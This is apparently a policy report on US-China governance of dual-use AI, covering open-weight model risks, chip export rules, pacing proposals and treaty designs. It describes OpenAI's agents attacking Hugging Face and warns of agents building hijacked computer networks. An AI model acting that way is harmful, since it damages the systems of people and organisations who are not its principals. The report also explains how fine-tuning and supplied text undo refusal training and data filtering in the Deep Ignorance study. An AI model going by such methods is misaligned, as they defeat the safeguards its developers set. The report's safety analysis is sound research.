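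AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyber work when it came out, but still well behind the best private American models. The October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. That estimate is higher than most of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap is growing.

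All these figures depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, objects that CAISI and Epoch AI use very simple set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

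The lag gives defenders some time to prepare, though a few months may not be enough. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them in an update. An open model can therefore make routine software repairs more dangerous, even if better private models exist.

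Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If this continues, a capability that now needs a private American data centre could be available within months to anyone with a suitable server, and soon afterwards to anyone with a good home computer.

### The case for open weights

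AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing dangerous models "persistent and irreversible", but it also describes substantial benefits of open weights. For example, a hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a technology company. The hospital can also adapt the model to its work and keep using it if the developer goes out of business. Researchers can study the weights directly, which helps with some kinds of safety research.

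Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't rebuild its defences in the week it can take a ransomware gang to change its tactics.

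China also argues that published weights help poorer countries. Few of them can afford to train a frontier model, and if they rent one from a foreign company, that company or its government can raise the price or cut them off. With published weights, a university in Nairobi can adapt a model to Swahili and keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government later decides. China has made access to AI a diplomatic cause. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors.

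This argument is a good one, though it also suits China's commercial interests. American export controls have shown that access to technology can depend on foreign policy, and a ban on open weights would affect many countries that had no part in negotiating it. Open weights are less useful to these countries when the models are very large, because such models need many chips to run. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 chips for running K3 as a service. Poorer countries may also be more exposed to attacks that use open models, because they tend to have fewer security specialists and older software.

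Washington is less hostile to open weights than the dispute over K3 might suggest. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models doesn't cover open ones so far.

The added risk of a new release depends on what people can already download. Anyone can already download GLM-5.2, so a second model of the same strength adds little risk. A rule on publication would therefore matter most for the first open model to reach a new level of dangerous capability. Officials would have to judge before release whether a model reaches that level, and testing for this is difficult.

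### Staged access and filtered training data

A developer that intends to publish a model can first give access to a small group of defenders, then to paying customers through its own servers, and release the weights last. It can stop at any point before publication if serious problems appear. Early users should access the model through those servers instead of receiving the weights, because the Mistral leak began with an early customer. The Firefox result also suggests waiting to publish until users have installed the fixes.

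Competition discourages developers from delaying the release of model weights. If rivals will publish a comparable model within four to seven months, a developer that withholds its weights for a year loses users and protects defenders for only part of that time. The United States and China could reduce this problem by agreeing on a minimum waiting period for models above some level of cyber ability. Anyone could see whether a developer had published too early, although by then nobody could recall the weights.

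Developers can also try to make a model safer to publish by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data. Most safeguards come later, when the developer trains a finished model to refuse harmful requests. Someone with the weights can usually undo this refusal training with a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would better resist such tampering.

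Researchers filtered biology that could help someone make a weapon out of the training data. An AI model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and a simple program searched the training text for them. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents intended for the last stage of training and restored the ones that seemed harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

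O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Filtering the training data reduced scores to about chance when the models couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

Next, they tried to put the missing knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing safeguards. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and a determined attacker could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing time. The dataset they used, together with its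 test questions, reportedly cost over $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material might cost more.

Filtering works much less well when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered many questions correctly when the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. No safeguard the researchers tested remained effective against further training combined with supplied text. However, a person who can already find the right text may not gain much from the model.

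The experiment is encouraging, but its models were far smaller than frontier models, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions rather than laboratory work. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to cyber-attack skills, because a good programming model can largely reconstruct those skills, while biology depends more on specific facts.

O'Brien and colleagues think the weakness they found could be useful in private models. A developer could filter dangerous biology out of the model, keep that material in a separate database, and let the model use it only for requests from trusted users. Vaccine researchers would get the help they need, and a thief who stole the weights but not the database would get a less dangerous model.

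## What a wider treaty would require of the two powers and of others

A developer can delay a release or filter its training data without anyone else's agreement, but a treaty on dual-use AI would need Washington and Beijing to accept limits that require them to give something up, and then to persuade other countries to accept the same limits.

### What each government would gain and give up

Washington wants above all to keep its lead. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," Trump said in July, according to Asia Times. Beijing wants better access to chips and a larger role in writing the rules. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in the same article, predicted before the September summit that the talks would produce only toothless clauses on risk, because Washington would not compromise on technology or export controls.

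An effective treaty would protect each country from the other's most dangerous models and from its own developers moving too hastily. The burdens it placed on the two countries would depend on its terms.

| Possible term | What Washington would give up | What Beijing would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cap on training compute | The chance to extend its lead, and in time the lead itself | The chance to overtake |
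| Declared and inspected chips | Some of its companies' secrecy | The same, plus secrecy about how many chips it has |
| Limit on publishing strong models | Little for now | Much of the commercial and diplomatic value of open weights |
| Chip sales in return for compliance | Its main brake on Chinese AI | Some of its drive to make its own chips |
| Shared body to set rules | Freedom to set its own | The same, but with more influence over American rules |

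A cap might require Beijing to give up less than the table suggests. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that China's greatest advantage lies in having more factories and industries in which to use AI, rather than in building the largest model. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they could accept a limit on the largest training runs as long as Chinese industry could keep using the models it has.

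An obvious trade would be for Washington to sell China more chips and for Beijing to let inspectors see where they went. This would work only if Beijing wants American chips enough to open its data centres, and the H200 licences are the best available test of that.

### The H200 offer

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, began reviewing licence applications case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). BIS had previously refused nearly all of them.

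The law firm Pillsbury summarises several conditions of the licences. A laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each batch. Shipments to China can't exceed half the volume that the maker sells for use in the United States. The buyer must also have procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the American government takes its share of the revenue through a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States for testing.

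The offer was large. If ten Chinese companies each bought the 75,000 H200 chips that Washington had reportedly cleared, they would acquire 750,000 in total. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but is about as fast, so the purchases would increase China's estimated stock of 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by a quarter to a half.

Chinese companies have bought few of the chips that the US licenses for sale to China. The Straits Times reports that on 20 November Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind. He called the H200 the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, and Mint reports that he expects no change in that policy.

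The shortage of orders doesn't show that Chinese developers have enough chips, since many of them rent or smuggle better ones. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) notes that at the time of the May summit, Nvidia was still seeking the Chinese government's approval to sell the H200. Officials worried about dependence and about tampering during the American tests may be holding back companies that want to buy. If so, offering more H200s would do little to persuade Beijing to accept inspectors. Beijing would probably ask for faster chips or the machines to make its own, which Washington is much less willing to sell.

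### The rule of 16 November

Until this autumn, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent one in Malaysia. The rule that BIS released on 16 November and published three days later is meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.
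- The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A data centre that starts to serve a Chinese company above the limit needs permission, and one that already does so has 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that reports its shipments every month.
- Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

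The limit equals about 750 H100s at full power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the more realistic speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 39 days, but would need more than a year to match the pre-training of DeepSeek's largest V4 model. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several data centres without a licence. But the rule would count the chips together if the company linked them to train one model, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

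The rule would also produce some of the records an inspector would want. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre refuses to say, that counts against the sale. The monthly reports list the type, number and destination of the chips. A treaty would need much the same list, but Washington is collecting this information to deny chips to China, so Beijing has no reason to help.

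The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it more power over remote access. A court could decide that BIS needed that law before it could issue the rule.

While tightening control of chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the Biden-era licence requirement for exporting unpublished model weights, which it had never enforced. The United States would therefore need new regulations to implement a treaty that limited transfers of weights.

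### Leverage, grievance and spur

Washington has already eased export controls to calm relations with China. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to many of their subsidiaries. Less than two months later it suspended that extension because of trade talks, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that BIS has since prolonged the suspension. Washington could use the remote-access rule in the same way. The trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, public comments on the rule close on 19 January, and the 90 days for existing data centres end on 17 February, so negotiators could soften the rule before it does most of its damage to Chinese companies.

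Leverage of this kind works only if Beijing believes that Washington would lift a control in return for a concession. American statements give it reason to doubt this. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced measures to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips, which sounds more like a permanent aim than a bargaining position. The timing of recent measures adds to the doubt. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026) reports that about two weeks after Trump left Beijing in May, the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements against Chinese companies even outside China. The November rule appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

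Beijing's complaint goes beyond the loss of chips. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that the commerce ministry objected to interference in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and said the rule departs from what the two presidents had agreed. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the foreign ministry accused the US of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the AI dialogue too.

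Complaints have occasionally worked. In May 2025, the United States said in guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated its export controls. China protested through the trade talks, and Washington changed the text to a warning about risks, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs, uphold consensus* (2025). Beijing said the guidance was still discriminatory.

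Chinese commentators say each new control pushes the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. They are partly right, because the controls have made an existing policy more urgent. China adopted a national plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the United States began to tighten its controls on advanced chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. So far the controls have held China back more than they have helped it, since Huawei still makes only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. But as Chinese production grows, Washington will have less leverage from offering or withholding chips, so it can probably win more concessions with them now than it could in 2030.

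Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in January. He argued that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years. He saw "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" during that time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right about the timing, leverage that Washington saves for later may be useless.

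### The dispute over slowing down

In July 2026, employees of the leading American developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,224 signatories according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone down together.

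In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and called for slowing AI development now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with similar faults could create a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models safer.

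Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democracies agree on common limits, and that their governments then seek coordination with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels for the talks with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the SALT agreement on missiles. The article objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. That objection seems correct, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers.

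Trump rejected the proposal within three days, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins". If that is true, every month of American restraint gives China a month to catch up, and extra safety work has to be worth more than the lost lead. Trump has been willing to restrain particular models, but he objects to a general slowdown, especially one that other countries would help to define. Fortune (2026) reports that his officials used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026.

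Chinese reactions were also hostile. Alberto quotes Global Times as calling the essay an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This was predictable, since the plan calls for both coordination from China and tighter controls on its chips.

American critics also suspected Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead. But this is a stronger reason to let someone else set the pace than to have no limit.

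### Does a lead make agreement easier or harder?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Governments may instead face a problem of trust, in which each would rather pause if it were sure the other had. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher ones are better for the side making the choice.

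| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust problem |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Good inspection would solve the trust problem, because a government that knew its rival had paused would score 3 by pausing too and only 2 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing would score 4, so the treaty would also need a penalty worth more than one point. The two columns differ in how attractive it is to race alone. A government that expects to dominate the world with its next model is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that expects to lose control of the model may have only a trust problem.

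The New Indian Express describes a more elaborate version by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Their model also accounts for the size of the lead. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up, which is what many people in Washington expect of China. The model's remedy is for the follower to become more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. This result comes from a mathematical model, but simple arithmetic supports it.

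Let W be the value of dominating AI, p one side's chance of winning the race, and r the chance that the race ends in a disaster costing each side D. Racing is then worth (1 − r)pW − rD to that side. An agreement that gives it a share s of W is better when

$$s>(1-r)\,p-\frac{rD}{W}.$$

With a 10% chance of disaster, and a disaster as bad as victory is good (D = W), two evenly matched rivals would each accept any share above 35%, so they could easily agree to an equal split. If one side has an 80% chance of winning, it will demand at least 62%, while the other will settle for 8%. A deal is still possible, but the leader would reject an equal split. If the disaster is five times as bad, the leader's minimum falls to 22%, and it would accept an equal split again.

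In theory, a lead therefore makes an equal treaty harder to reach and an unequal one easier, but the weaker side may refuse an unequal treaty because it expects to catch up. In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed to hand control of atomic energy to an international agency and to give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union refused terms that would have ended its own programme while America still had weapons, and it tested a bomb in 1949. The two countries did not freeze the number of their missile launchers until 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

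The 1922 naval treaty set unequal limits and held for more than a decade. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but it opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 of its own warships, some of them unfinished. It accepted equality with Britain, while Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of them. The ratio became a national grievance in Japan and helped to end the system. A leading power can apparently secure an agreement by giving up something visible, but it can't count on the other side accepting a lower limit indefinitely.

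Both governments would also need to agree on who is ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much, and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A government that feared such an advantage would be unlikely to sign a treaty that preserved it. The best time for a deal is probably when the leader expects its lead to shrink and the same accident has frightened both sides. In late 2026 both have reason to be frightened, but Washington is trying to widen its lead.

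### What would make a violator stop

Inspectors can report a violation, but someone has to respond. Trade penalties are the most familiar response, and they hurt both sides. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other to 145% and 125%, and by mid-May they had cut them to 30% and 10%. A penalty the punishing country abandons after a few weeks won't deter another country from building a model it could keep for years. Trade penalties work better against smaller countries. Under the November rule, Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, a threat Malaysia has to take seriously.

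Cutting off chips is a more precise penalty because it reduces the violator's capacity to train further models, but it works only if the violator depends on supplies that others control. The present American controls have already removed much of this threat, because a country that can't buy the best chips has little to lose by being denied them. A treaty that allowed regular sales would restore the threat, and Chinese leaders would probably see that as a reason to keep buying from Huawei.

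A cutoff would also take effect slowly. A country with two million chips, of which 5% fail each year, would still have 1.9 million a year after its last delivery, and it could complete many large training runs in that time. The cutoff would weaken its models several years later, so this penalty works better in a long competition than against a sudden breakout.

The Biden administration tried a version of this bargain with other countries. Under its January 2025 rule, countries that accepted security conditions could get American models and large numbers of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. China was not eligible, and the November rule has repealed the whole scheme.

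*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025, relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to dominating AI should expect its rivals to disable its project, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb it. The threat of these attacks would deter each state from trying to dominate AI. The three suggest that governments make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities.

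Their scheme has the considerable advantage of needing neither a treaty nor trust. But it requires each government to know when a rival's project has become intolerable. A treaty faces the same measurement problem, though a mistake under their scheme would have much worse consequences. The effects of sabotage also may not last. Stuxnet, the computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. An attack on a data centre would not affect model weights already copied elsewhere.

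Threats of sabotage could also make inspection harder to accept. A government that expected its rival to attack its data centres would be foolish to give that rival a list of them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the threat reduces how open a country can safely be. Such threats could undermine the incident channel too, because a government whose training run had failed without explanation might not believe a message saying it was an accident.

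### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed proposal for a strict treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe AI far beyond human ability could wipe out humanity, and they want to stop anyone from building it until it is safe to do so.

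The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Members would track new chips from the factory, inspect suspicious sites, protect whistleblowers and share intelligence. They would also ban research that made it easier to build superintelligence or get around the limits. They could take escalating protective measures against a dangerous project in a country that had not joined.

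At the usual speed, 16 H100s need 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore break the ban only very slowly, unless they secretly linked it to other clusters.

Those limits are also very strict. DeepSeek's largest V4 model used about ten times the permitted compute in pre-training alone. Sixteen chips fill two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to deal with universities, hospitals and thousands of small companies. The research ban is even more troubling, because officials would have to decide which mathematical ideas are too dangerous to study and then find out whether anyone was studying them. Without the ban, though, better methods would gradually make the compute limit useless.

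The draft addresses superintelligence more directly than the dual-use dangers that worry governments today. It would leave existing models in use. A copy of a trillion-weight model can run on 16 chips, which is just inside the limit for unregistered clusters, so a gang that already had a model good at cyber-attacks could keep using it. Scher and his colleagues would probably answer that such attacks are survivable.

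Neither government has accepted that extinction is a realistic prospect, the premise that would justify these burdens. A leader who believes it might agree to inspect every small cluster in the country, but one who calls the fear a hoax won't. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Their draft is still useful as an estimate of how much a government would have to control if it wanted to be sure.

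### Who else would have to join

The United States and China could limit their own companies, but they could not track new chips without the help of the countries that make them. The most important of these are Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and South Korea, home to two of the three main memory makers. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits, and Japan supplies other essential tools.

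Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would oppose letting it sign a treaty as a state. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, but the agency inspects its nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States. Inspectors could visit TSMC's factories under a similar arrangement if Beijing chose not to object.

Countries with large data centres would have to join too, or companies would move their training there. The five countries named in the November rule, the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states are obvious candidates. Some have begun to collect the necessary information for their own reasons. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

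Washington is already organising many of these countries without China. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The group includes important suppliers and hosts, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. It could one day help enforce a treaty, but Beijing will probably see it as part of the effort to contain China. Membership also gives limited protection from Washington, as BIS listed Singapore among the countries with a high risk of diversion the day after it signed the declaration.

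A government, university or criminal group in almost any country can run a copied model with only a couple of servers, and inspectors couldn't check every server. A treaty would have to require those countries to punish misuse at home and help trace attacks, which is roughly what governments already ask of one another about cybercrime.

### Two powers first, or the United Nations

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries bargained for changes, and the treaty opened for signature the next year. Countries without nuclear weapons won promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and of eventual disarmament. China and France stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

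An AI treaty could follow the same course. Two governments can agree faster than 190, and the United States and China control most of what needs limiting. Other countries would want something in return, presumably access to models and chips, and would resent rules that let those two keep abilities they denied to everyone else.

A treaty negotiated through the United Nations would start with wider support, but the strongest powers could ignore it. In 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. A UN ban on dangerous AI would be similarly ineffective without the United States and China.

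American politics are a further obstacle to either kind of treaty. The Senate must approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority, and in 1999 it rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it as easily as Trump dropped the Geneva dialogue. Beijing would have to weigh that risk before making permanent concessions in return.

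### The UN's AI institutions and China's alternative

In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on civilian AI. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, by consensus in March, and the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, in July. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military uses.

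In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts are to report each year on what research shows about AI's opportunities and risks. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, and the United States cast one of the two votes against. Governments and others discuss policy at the Global Dialogue, which has meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

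The panel could help treaty negotiators by giving them a common account of the dangers, as the UN's climate panel does for its field. It can't inspect a data centre or require a developer to hand over a model. Its mandate also covers only non-military AI, which is an awkward boundary for abilities that have both civilian and military uses.

China supports the UN process and has also proposed a body of its own. In November 2025, Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that a World AI Cooperation Organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi again called for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety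 Coordination* (2026).

The proposed organisation, based in Shanghai and led by China, would give Beijing the influence over rules that it wants, and poorer countries might welcome it if it offered them technology. But the United States would consider it a poor inspector of Chinese data centres. Beijing has also said much more about cooperation and development than about intrusive checks on its own developers.

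Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything to "control or stifle" AI, and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management. He discussed AI safety with Xi the same day. His words seem to leave room for a bargain between the two presidents that no international body would supervise, but they leave very little room for an inspectorate like the IAEA.

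### The G20 summit in Miami

G20 leaders will meet at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December, and WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) lists China among the countries taking part. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that G20 ministers backed the Carolina Principles, an American framework for AI, in September and that the leaders are due to adopt it at the summit. The framework encourages governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and work closely with companies when assessing technology.

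InfoCom reports that all 20 members, including China and Russia, supported the principles. That count is puzzling because Washington had said it would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting during the US presidency of the group (Martí Noticias, *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*).

Beijing's support shows that it will sign an American text on AI that commits it to little. The principles contain no limit on models or training, and their advice against new regulators is hard to reconcile with the inspectorate that a treaty would need. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the ministers that AI was creating new threats and that innovation had to be accompanied by close international coordination. If Trump and Xi want to go further in Miami, they will probably do so in their own meeting.
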